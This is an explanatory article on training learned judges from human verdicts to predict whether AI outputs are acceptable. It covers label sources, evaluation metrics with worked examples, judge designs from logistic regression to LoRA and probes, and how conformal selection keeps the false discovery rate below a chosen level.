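# Training judges on human verdicts to predict whether AI outputs are acceptable, and how many labels they need

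## What a learned judge is and how its success is measured

A learned judge is a model that predicts whether a person would find an AI output acceptable. Developers train it on a modest number of outputs that people have already labeled, then run it on outputs nobody has checked. For example, a language model may have answered 8,000 trivia questions when staff have time to check perhaps 500 of the answers. The learned judge is then used to choose which of the other 7,500 go straight to the user and which go to a person for review. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) studied a similar problem in *Conformal Alignment*, using 8,000 questions from the public TriviaQA collection and sets of as few as 100 checked answers.

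The 500 checked answers form the reference set, the outputs whose true verdicts are already known. A human verdict is the mark a person gives an output, usually "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and sometimes a rating. The learned judge uses measurable features of each output, such as how much the model's answers agree when it answers the same question twenty times. It is fitted to the reference set to predict the verdicts from these features. The judge then gives each output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. Gui and colleagues call the fitted judge an "alignment predictor", where "alignment" means only that the output has whatever property the user cares about.

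A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that does the same job by following written grading instructions, without any fitting. It needs no labels to run, but checking whether its grades are good requires them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) combines the two kinds by fitting a model to predict whether a particular prompted judge's score will be close to a human expert's score on a given item.

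### Where the labels come from

In the simplest case, a person reads the output and decides whether it is acceptable. For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected more than 23,000 such verdicts on answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Each rater saw the question, the passage, a reference answer and the answer under test. The rater first decided whether the tested answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, the rater decided whether it would tell the asker at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading.

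That is slow and expensive, so in much of the work on question answering, a person supplies a reference answer once and a rule compares the model's output with it. A popular rule is ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Gui and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable when its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3, without anyone reading the answer. This is a proxy label, and a judge fitted to it learns to predict ROUGE-L, which may not match a reader's opinion. Gui and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their other application, radiology reports, and suggest trying the method on real human evaluations.

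The label can also come from another model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as correct, incorrect or refused. A prompted judge can therefore be an alternative to the learned judge in one study and the source of its labels in another, so it helps to check what any reported accuracy was measured against.

The source of the labels matters a good deal. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers from three small language models, marking an answer as bad if it contradicted the reference or made a false specific claim. They then labelled the same answers automatically and measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa between two people was 0.81 on the 300 answers they both labelled.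 For automatic labels based on ROUGE-L, it was between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on which model had written the answers. The best ROUGE-L cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the conventional 0.3.

The performance of the prompted judges in the same study depended on their instructions. With a prompt about whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had passed, for a kappa of 0.02. Most short reference answers leave out true details, and the judge was treating each extra detail as a fault. A prompt that told it to flag only contradictions and false claims raised kappa to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on those answers barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. All of these figures rest mainly on one annotator's labels, so the second decimal means little, but the rise from 0.02 to 0.62 is too large to attribute to that annotator's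 quirks.

*The Illusion of Progress* found a similar problem with the 0.3 rule. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, people judged only 40% to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked wrong. The 200 answers were chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than on an ordinary sample.

### Fitting, calibrating and testing

Labels are used to fit, calibrate and test a judge. Fitting sets the judge's internal weights. Calibrating chooses the cut-off above which the judge accepts an output. Testing estimates how well the finished judge, including its cut-off, will do on new outputs. For example, *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) divides 1,000 questions into 400 for fitting, 400 for calibrating and 200 for testing.

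Using the same 1,000 items for fitting, calibration and testing would make the judge look better than it is. A flexible judge partly memorises the items in its fitting set. It scores acceptable outputs there too high and unacceptable ones too low, so the two groups look better separated than they are. A cut-off chosen on those items will seem safe but let through too many bad outputs on new items. Testing on the calibration items also overstates performance, though less, because the cut-off was chosen to do well on those items.

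Tuning even a single number on the same answers used for scoring can inflate the score. When Valjakka and colleagues chose the ROUGE-L cut-off on the same 300 Llama-3-8B answers they scored it on, kappa was 0.40. When they chose it on two thirds of the answers and scored it on the remaining third, rotating until every answer had been scored, kappa fell to 0.35. For BERTScore, which compares the meanings of texts through a neural network, kappa fell from 0.39 to 0.32. The score can be inflated more for a judge with dozens of weights, and less when the set is larger. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, chose a cut-off for an image classifier on about 5,000 images, aiming for 1% error, and got 0.79% on those images and 0.92% on another 5,000.

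Splitting the labels does not correct for a reference set that differs from the outputs the judge will later evaluate. The statistical guarantees for learned judges assume exchangeability, meaning that the reference items and the new items could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. If the 500 checked answers are all about sport and the other 7,500 are not, the assumption fails no matter how the 500 are split.

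### The measures, worked on ten outputs

The ten outputs below are invented. The first rater's verdict counts as the truth, and the judge accepts any output that scores at least 0.7 and refers the rest to a person.

| Output | Judge's score | First rater: acceptable? | Second rater: acceptable? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes | accept |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | yes | accept |
| 3 | 0.85 | yes | yes | accept |
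| 4 | 0.80 | no | yes | accept |
| 5 | 0.75 | yes | yes | accept |
| 6 | 0.60 | yes | yes | refer |
| 7 | 0.40 | no | no | refer |
| 8 | 0.30 | yes | no | refer |
| 9 | 0.20 | no | no | refer |
| 10 | 0.10 | no | no | refer |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts the judge gets right. If a referral counts as "not acceptable", the judge is wrong on outputs 4, 6 and 8, so its accuracy is 7/10, or 70%.

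Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can make a useless judge look good when most outputs are acceptable. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from safety testing with 83 violations among 1,000 responses. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 91.7%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes. On this measure the first judge is ahead, 81% to 75%, and a judge that accepts everything scores 50% whatever the mix. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of 4/6 and 3/4, about 71%.

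AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six acceptable and four unacceptable outputs make 24 such pairs. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 outscore all four unacceptable ones, outputs 5 and 6 outscore three each, and output 8 outscores two. So 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

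Flaws in the labels carry over into the AUROC computed from them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a score based on how improbable Mistral's answers were under the model itself had an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of questions when ROUGE-L supplied the labels, but 0.58 when GPT-4o-mini did. Length is one likely reason. If a labelling rule marks long answers down and the score also depends on length, the score and the labels will agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a shared bias of this kind distorts AUROC rankings. They also found that prompted judges were the least length-biased of the labelling methods they tried.

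Calibration error measures how far the scores are from being accurate probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) sorts predictions into ten bins of equal size and averages the gaps between predicted and actual rates. Ten outputs are too few for ten bins, so this example uses two bins of five. The top five outputs have a mean score of 0.85, and four of them are acceptable (0.80), a gap of 0.05. The bottom five have a mean score of 0.32, and two of them are acceptable (0.40), a gap of 0.08. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.065.

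A judge can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 90% of the outputs in a batch are acceptable, a judge that scores every output 0.9 has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Calibrating a cut-off is also different from having calibrated scores. If every score in the table were halved, the scores would be poor probabilities, but a cut-off of 0.35 would still accept the same five outputs.

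For the staff with 7,500 unchecked answers, the most relevant measures concern the answers the judge accepts. The judge in the table accepts five outputs, one of them bad, so the share of bad outputs among those accepted is 1/5. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share over repeated draws of the data, with the share counted as zero when the judge accepts nothing. Because the FDR is an average, a judge with an FDR of 10% will sometimes accept a batch with more than 10% bad outputs. Power is the expected share of the truly acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, here 4/6. Coverage is the share of all items on which the judge gives a verdict instead of abstaining, here 5/10 if referral counts as abstention.

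Changing the cut-off changes the false share, power and coverage, though not always in the expected direction. Lowering it to 0.6 adds output 6, which is acceptable, so the false share falls to 1/6 while power rises to 5/6 and coverage to 60%. Lowering it again to 0.3 accepts every acceptable output but raises the false share to 2/8. Researchers often fix one quantity and compare another. For example, if at least 80% of accepted outputs must be acceptable, this judge can cover at most 60% of outputs.

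A judge can be right on average over all items and still be wrong about most of the items it accepts. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a search for HIV drugs in which only 3% of the candidate molecules were active. A standard method produced predictions that contained the truth about 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the molecules it singled out as active were inactive. For most molecules the prediction was "active or inactive", which cannot be wrong, so all the errors fell on the few molecules that anyone would have acted on.

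Krippendorff's alpha applies to the labels themselves and measures how well raters agree after correcting for chance. It is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) works through the formula for yes/no labels. The two raters in the table differ on outputs 4 and 8, two of the 10 outputs, so observed disagreement is 0.2. Their 20 marks include 12 yeses and 8 noes, so two marks drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or 0.505, which is the expected disagreement. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60, below the customary standard of 0.8. The raters of Bulian and colleagues reached 0.84.

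Alpha can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. If two raters each reject one output in ten, but not the same one, they agree on the other eight, yet alpha is −0.06. Collot and colleagues raise this objection and add that agreement between raters is not the same as accuracy against the truth. Both points are correct, but when the "truth" is one person's opinion, it is still sensible to want a second person's.

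### A short history

The earliest precursor of the learned judge is selective prediction, in which a classifier may abstain when in doubt. Chow introduced the idea in work on character recognition in 1957, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small classifier on seven simple features to predict whether a question-answering model was right. This was effectively a learned judge, though its labels came from exact matching with reference answers. In 2022, Bulian and colleagues trained the language model BERT on their human rulings to classify answer equivalence. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models for the probability that their own answers were correct, which has since been used both as an input to learned judges and as a baseline against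 them. The conformal selection method of Jin and Candès (preprint 2022, journal version 2023) sets the cut-off for any predictor so that the FDR stays below a chosen level. Gui, Jin and Ren applied it to the outputs of large pre-trained models in 2024 as Conformal Alignment. *ACS* (2025) has since achieved higher power than conformal selection on question-answering data, again with ROUGE-L labels. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) addresses the case where the true calibration labels are unobservable and proxies are used instead. In that case, the FDR guarantee can fail only if the proxy labels disagree with the true ones.

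## Four ways to fit a judge to human verdicts

The four main designs differ in what the judge takes as input and how many parameters developers fit to the labels. The first is a small classifier that uses a few measurements of each output. The second is a classifier that takes the text itself as input. The third applies a correction to the grades of a prompted judge, and the fourth retrains the language model that does the grading. Probes are a variant of the first design in which the measurements come from inside a language model.

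### A small classifier on uncertainty features

Gui and colleagues built a judge of trivia answers that uses 13 numbers, most of which measure how much a model's answers vary across 20 attempts at the same question. They assume that a model will keep repeating an answer it has learned well but will give varying answers when it is guessing.

The simplest classifier for such numbers is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a weight b, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability p that the output is acceptable:

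z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The total z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The constant and the 13 weights make 14 fitted parameters. Fitting finds the values that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average across all the outputs of −ln p for each one that people accepted and −ln(1 − p) for each one they rejected.

An invented judge with two features shows the arithmetic. One feature is the average similarity of the 20 answers, from 0 to 1, and the other is the number of groups they form when answers with the same meaning go together. Suppose that fitting gives:

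log-odds = −1.5 + 4 × similarity − 0.3 × number of meaning groups

For a question with similarity 0.8 and 2 groups, the log-odds are −1.5 + 3.2 − 0.6 = 1.1, and the probability is about 0.75. With similarity 0.2 and 9 groups, the log-odds are −1.5 + 0.8 − 2.7 = −3.4, and the probability is about 0.03. Each extra group multiplies the odds by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. If people accepted both answers, the first would add 0.29 to the total loss and the second 3.4, so a few surprising labels can change the weights a lot.

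Gui and colleagues also tried two classifiers built from decision trees, which split the outputs using yes/no questions such as "are there more than four groups?". A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the labelled outputs. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the remaining loss. Trees can capture combinations that a weighted sum misses, for example that low similarity matters less when there are only two groups. They also have more parameters to fit, since 100 trees of depth three can contain 700 splits and 800 end values.

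### Computing the features from twenty answers

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra", "Definitely Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The calculations are the same for 20 answers.

Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L score over all pairs of answers. The three pairs of Canberra answers score 0.67, 0.40 and 0.33, and the other seven pairs score zero, so the average is only 0.14, although three of the five answers agree. Jaccard similarity, a simpler measure, is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores word order and handles negation badly. For example, "It is safe" and "It is not safe" score 0.75.

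To compare meanings, researchers use a small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other when read with the question. They then count the groups, of which there are three in the example. In a manual check of 300 generated answers, the model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text.

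The count treats a group of 18 answers and a group of one alike. Semantic entropy also uses the probability of each group, p(c), which is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If the five answers above are equally likely, the groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.61. With 20 equally likely answers in three groups, the entropy is 0.39 if the groups have 18, 1 and 1 members, and 1.10 if they have 7, 7 and 6. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026), a variant, forms the groups from distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

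In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) developed features that can be computed without deciding outright which answers belong together. They treat each answer as a point in a network, where the strength of the link between two answers is their similarity. An answer's degree is the sum of its links, including the link to itself, divided by the number of answers. If similarity is 1 within a meaning group and 0 across groups, each Canberra answer has a degree of 3/5 and "Sydney" has a degree of 1/5.

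Eccentricity measures how far an answer lies from the centre of the network. Lin and colleagues compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W is the table of similarities, D is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total similarity, and I is the identity matrix. Each answer's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, which places similar answers close together. With three eigenvectors, each Canberra answer is 0.37 from the average position and "Sydney" is 0.89. The sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ is another feature. It equals the number of groups when every similarity is 0 or 1, and otherwise changes smoothly with the similarities.

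Gui and colleagues computed 12 features. Nine are the degree, eccentricity and eigenvalue features, each computed with three kinds of similarity: word overlap, the probability that one answer implies the other, and the probability that the two do not contradict each other. The other three are lexical similarity, the number of groups and semantic entropy.

The last feature, P(True), uses Kadavath and colleagues' method for getting a model's own probability that its answer is true. The model is given the question, some brainstormed answers and the answer under test, and judges whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The feature is the probability it assigns to "A". Kadavath and colleagues found that showing the model many of its own sampled answers improved this self-assessment.

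Some of these features describe the question and others describe a particular answer. Semantic entropy is the same whether the system answers "Canberra" or "Sydney", so a judge with only question-level features would give both the same score. Degree, eccentricity and P(True) can differ between the two answers. Lin and colleagues found that answer-level measures were generally better at predicting whether an individual answer was right.

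Most of the added computation comes from sampling extra answers. Twenty may not always be necessary, since Lin and colleagues got a large improvement on TriviaQA with three. A more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer 20 times, similarity is 1 and there is one group, so the invented judge above would give that answer a probability of 0.90.

A model's past performance on similar questions can help predict whether its new answer is correct. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, set aside some of their labelled questions as a lookup table. For each new question, they found the 20 most similar questions in the table and recorded how similar each was and whether the model had answered it correctly. These values, together with their averages and standard deviations,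 added 44 features to the uncertainty scores. They fitted a random forest and a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and kept whichever had the higher AUROC. This method beat the best single uncertainty score in 11 of 12 combinations of GPT-4.1 models and question sets, though often narrowly.

### A classifier that takes the text as input

A text classifier such as BERT needs no hand-made features. Its input is the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, joined into one text with separators between them. The network turns this text into a vector h, which has 768 numbers in the standard small version of BERT, and a final layer turns the vector into a probability:

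p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The loss is again cross-entropy. The final layer has only 769 parameters (the 768 weights in w and the constant b), but developers usually train the whole network, which has about 110 million. Thousands of labels can be enough, instead of millions, because BERT has already learned much about language from unlabelled text. Bulian and colleagues trained their answer-equivalence classifier on human verdicts this way.

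The reference answer makes the task much easier because the classifier only has to compare two answers and does not need to know the capital of Australia. Needing a reference also limits where the judge is useful. A developer testing a new model on a fixed set of questions already has the references, but in a live system answering questions from the public, the classifier would have to work from the question and the candidate answer alone.

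APRICOT, a 2024 method by Ulmer and colleagues, trains a classifier on embeddings of the question and answer, without a reference. When Mbacke and colleagues ran it with default settings, its AUROC was about chance, ranging from 0.41 to 0.54 across the 12 combinations. On one set of science questions its calibration error was 0.966, which is possible only if it was extremely confident and almost always wrong. Always predicting the share of correct answers in the labelled set would have avoided that, so the training probably failed, and these results are only weak evidence against the design. Mbacke and colleagues say tuning would probably have helped.

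They also tried adding embeddings of the questions to their own features and saw no consistent gain. They suggest that such long vectors need more complex classifiers and more training data. *Who Judges the Judge?* compresses each embedding to ten values and adds simple measurements such as word count, readability and the number of named entities. The researchers fitted an XGBoost model to these features. They put human and model scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and chose how close a prompted judge's score had to be to the human score to count as "good". The choice of threshold changes what the classifier learns.

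### Mapping a prompted judge's scores to human ratings

A prompted judge may consistently score outputs too high, or use only the top of the scale. If so, a small set of human ratings may be enough to correct its scores without changing the judge itself.

The correction works better with a finer input than a single whole-number grade. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time. The researchers instead averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for grade 3, 0.6 for grade 4 and 0.3 for grade 5 give a score of 4.2. This score does not depend on a random draw and rarely ties with another response's score. A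 similar method is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

Platt scaling then fits a logistic curve to the judge's score j:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Aj + B)))

Only A and B need fitting, usually with cross-entropy loss. Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, which divides the judge's log-odds to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. When Mbacke and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, calibration error fell from 0.322 to 0.016.

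Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error against the human ratings, without assuming a smooth curve. Suppose outputs that the judge scored 1 to 5 have average human ratings of 1.5, 2.6, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.5. The second and third averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and both become 2.4 if the two groups are the same size. On a five-point scale, the method fits at most five values. With continuous scores, it can fit as many values as there are labels, so the function may follow noise in a small sample.

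Ordinal logit is designed for ratings whose order is meaningful but whose spacing may be uneven. It models the probability that a person's rating is k or lower:

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₖ − βj)))

A five-point scale needs five parameters, four thresholds θ and one slope β. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual rating.

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 such corrections on five sets of human ratings, using GPT-5 and three other judges. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It lines up the distribution of the judge's scores with the distribution of human scores. For example, if the judge gives 3 or less to a fifth of outputs and people give 2 or less to a fifth, a judge's 3 becomes a 2. The median error fell by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

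The median rank correlation with human ratings, however, was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is unavoidable for Platt scaling, isotonic regression and quantile matching, because a function that never decreases cannot move an output above one that the judge scored higher. Platt scaling with a positive A therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to accept the best outputs. The correction helps when the number itself matters, for instance when estimating a system's average quality or comparing an output's risk with the cost of a human check.

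### Adapting the language model

Developers can change a prompted judge's ranking by training the language model on the human verdicts. Each training example is a prompt, containing the grading instructions and the output, followed by a person's verdict. The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p(verdict | prompt). Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, often billions of them.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses:

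W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 8. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed constant.) A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but with r = 8 its correction has only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million weights.

Soft prompts change even less. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the text, in the same format as the vectors that represent words. Training adjusts only these vectors. Twenty vectors of length 4,096 contain 81,920 parameters.

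A verdict can also concern a question rather than a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, without proposing one. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

### Probes: small classifiers on internal activations

A probe has the same form as the small classifier on uncertainty features, but its features are a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. The model itself stays fixed. A linear probe takes the activation vector h from one layer, usually at the last word of the input, and computes a weighted sum:

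z = w·h + b

The sum can serve as a score directly or go through the logistic curve. A probe on activations of length 4,096 has 4,097 parameters. It needs no extra samples but requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface don't normally provide.

Probes can predict whether a model will answer correctly before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this with a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question. A network with 256 hidden units, which has more than 256 times as many weights, did little or no better when models answered normally. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length first, the network raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 in one test.

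Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, instead trained linear probes to predict whether a prompted judge's choice between two responses was right. They trained the probes to minimize the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if it was wrong). For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probes' calibration error on correctness questions was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence.

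RewardBench is an easier set, on which the judges were usually right. The probes' probabilities were too low there, and the judges' stated confidence was often better calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues call the probes conservative and think this could suit high-stakes uses. But the probabilities may have been too low because the probes learned how often the judges were right on harder material. If so, new labels from the easier set would probably correct much of the error.

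Probes can also predict the human verdict directly. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which the better-looking response is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than chance, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy may have come from superficial cues, since always choosing the shorter response scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

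Probes are less clearly useful for a judge that grades one output at a time. On two sets of 80 human-scored answers in Indian languages, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did no better than the judges' own scores. Girrbach and colleagues found probes useful for rating single responses, mainly with judges whose output probabilities were poorly calibrated. The two results may not conflict, since 80 answers is a small sample, but the LLMBar gains are a poor guide to how much a probe would help in ordinary grading.

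### Why fewer parameters usually need fewer labels

Every fitted parameter is estimated from a limited sample, and its error adds to the judge's errors. If a model of the right form has k parameters and is fitted to n labels, with n much larger than k, a standard approximation is that its cross-entropy loss on new outputs will exceed the best achievable with that form by about k/(2n) on average. With 14 parameters, the excess is 0.028 for 250 labels and 0.14 for 50 labels, the number Gui and colleagues had for fitting in their smallest experiment. For comparison, assigning every output a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69.

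The designs are very far apart on this count:

| What the labels determine | Fitted parameters | Parameters per label, with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.004 |
| Ordinal logit, five-point scale | 5 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on 13 features | 14 | 0.03 |
| Linear probe, activations of length 4,096 | 4,097 | 8 |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 | 164 |
| LoRA, as in the example above | 4.2 million | 8,400 |
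| BERT, all weights | 110 million | 220,000 |
| Full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter model | 23.6 billion | 47 million |

The approximation does not apply to the probe or the methods below it. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters can almost always reproduce 500 verdicts perfectly, even if the verdicts are random. Developers limit this memorising by adding a penalty for large weights, stopping training early, or starting from a model that already does the task fairly well. These techniques restrict how much the labels can change the judge, which matters more than the number of parameters.

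Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparisons show that the number of trained parameters can be an unreliable guide to a judge's accuracy. When they fully fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a 41-parameter probe fitted to the same labels reached 75.3%. This isn't clear evidence that training fewer parameters is better, because they used a standard training recipe without tuning it, and most of the drop was on safety questions. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of labels, LoRA raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%. A method with far more parameters can be more accurate if it starts from a capable model and changes it in a restricted way.

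Small judges learn quickly but stop improving early. When Subasic and colleagues fitted their score corrections to ten times as many labels, the error fell by only 4.3%. Most of the remaining error came from the prompted judge's mistakes, which remapping its scores could not fix.

A feature classifier is limited in the same way, because it can reweight its features but cannot add information to them. When Mbacke and colleagues removed the features based on repeated sampling, AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 0.782 to 0.667, although the labels were the same. The best sampling-based score had reached 0.769 without a fitted classifier, so most of the judge's performance on SimpleQA came from sampling-based features. More labels could not have supplied the information in the removed features. A text classifier or an adapted language model can learn new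 distinctions from the labels, such as which omissions a reader would mind, but it needs enough examples of them.

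## What statistical theory guarantees from a small labelled set

A judge fitted to a few hundred labels will make mistakes, and nobody can know in advance how many. Gui and colleagues' Conformal Alignment method keeps the false discovery rate at or below a level α that the user picks, even if the judge is bad. The number of labels and the quality of the judge determine how many outputs the method can accept within that limit.

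### From labels to accepted outputs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the reference set at random into a fitting part and a calibration part with n items.
2. Fit the judge to the fitting part only.
3. Score the n calibration items and the m new outputs with the judge.
4. Give each new output a conformal p-value, p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration items scoring at least as high) / (n + 1).
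5. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. Accept the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

A small p-value means few outputs known to be unacceptable scored as high as the new one. The 1 in the numerator counts the new output as if it were unacceptable, so the p-value is never zero. The last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which statisticians have used since 1995 to limit false findings when they test many hypotheses at once.

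Suppose we have 19 calibration items, and the four unacceptable ones score 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. Five new outputs arrive and α is 0.1, so the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.1k/5.

| New output's score | Unacceptable calibration items scoring at least as high | p-value | Rank k | Limit 0.1k/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.06 |
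| 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 |

The procedure accepts the top three outputs because 3 is the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. The best output would have failed on its own, since its p-value of 0.05 is above its limit of 0.02. The procedure accepts it because two other outputs did equally well.

The same rule has a more intuitive form. For any cut-off, estimate the share of bad outputs among those accepted as

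m × (1 + unacceptable calibration items above the cut-off) / ((n + 1) × new outputs above the cut-off)

and use the lowest cut-off at which the estimate is at most α. Accepting three outputs gives 5 × 1 / (20 × 3), or 0.083. Accepting four gives 5 × 2 / (20 × 4), or 0.125, which is too high. The 15 acceptable calibration items enter only through n, but they matter, because they are the evidence that bad outputs are fairly rare.

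### Why the false discovery rate stays below α

Gui and colleagues adapted a theorem of Jin and Candès to prove that this procedure has an FDR of at most α. The proof assumes that each new output is exchangeable with the calibration items, given the other new outputs. It also assumes that no scores are tied, which adding a little random noise can ensure, and that the judge was fitted without the calibration labels. It assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or the distribution of the data.

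Users can often ensure exchangeability by how they select answers to check. If staff pick 500 of 8,000 answers at random, the checked and unchecked answers are exchangeable, even if many of the questions are related. The theorem may not apply if staff check the first 500 to arrive or the 500 that look most suspicious.

For a single new output the proof is short. Put the new output together with the 19 calibration items, making 20 in all. To be unacceptable and have a p-value of 0.05, the new output must be the highest-scoring unacceptable item of the 20. Only one item can hold that place, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability is at most 1/20. To be unacceptable and have a p-value of 0.10 or less, it must be one of the top two unacceptable items, which has a probability of at most 2/20. In general, for any level t:

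P(output is unacceptable and p ≤ t) ≤ t

This does not depend on how good the judge is. A bad judge puts the wrong items at the top, but the new output is no more likely to be among them than any calibration item is.

The inequality caps at 5% the probability that an output is unacceptable and has a p-value of 0.05 or less. Among unacceptable outputs alone, the share with such a p-value can be higher. If a fifth of all outputs are unacceptable, that share can be as high as a quarter, since a quarter of a fifth is 5%.

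Suppose the procedure accepts k of m new outputs. Every accepted output has a p-value of at most αk/m. If k were fixed in advance, each output would have a probability of at most αk/m of being both unacceptable and accepted. Each unacceptable output that is accepted adds 1/k to the share of accepted outputs that are unacceptable. Each of the m outputs would therefore add at most α/m to the expected share, which would be at most α in total.

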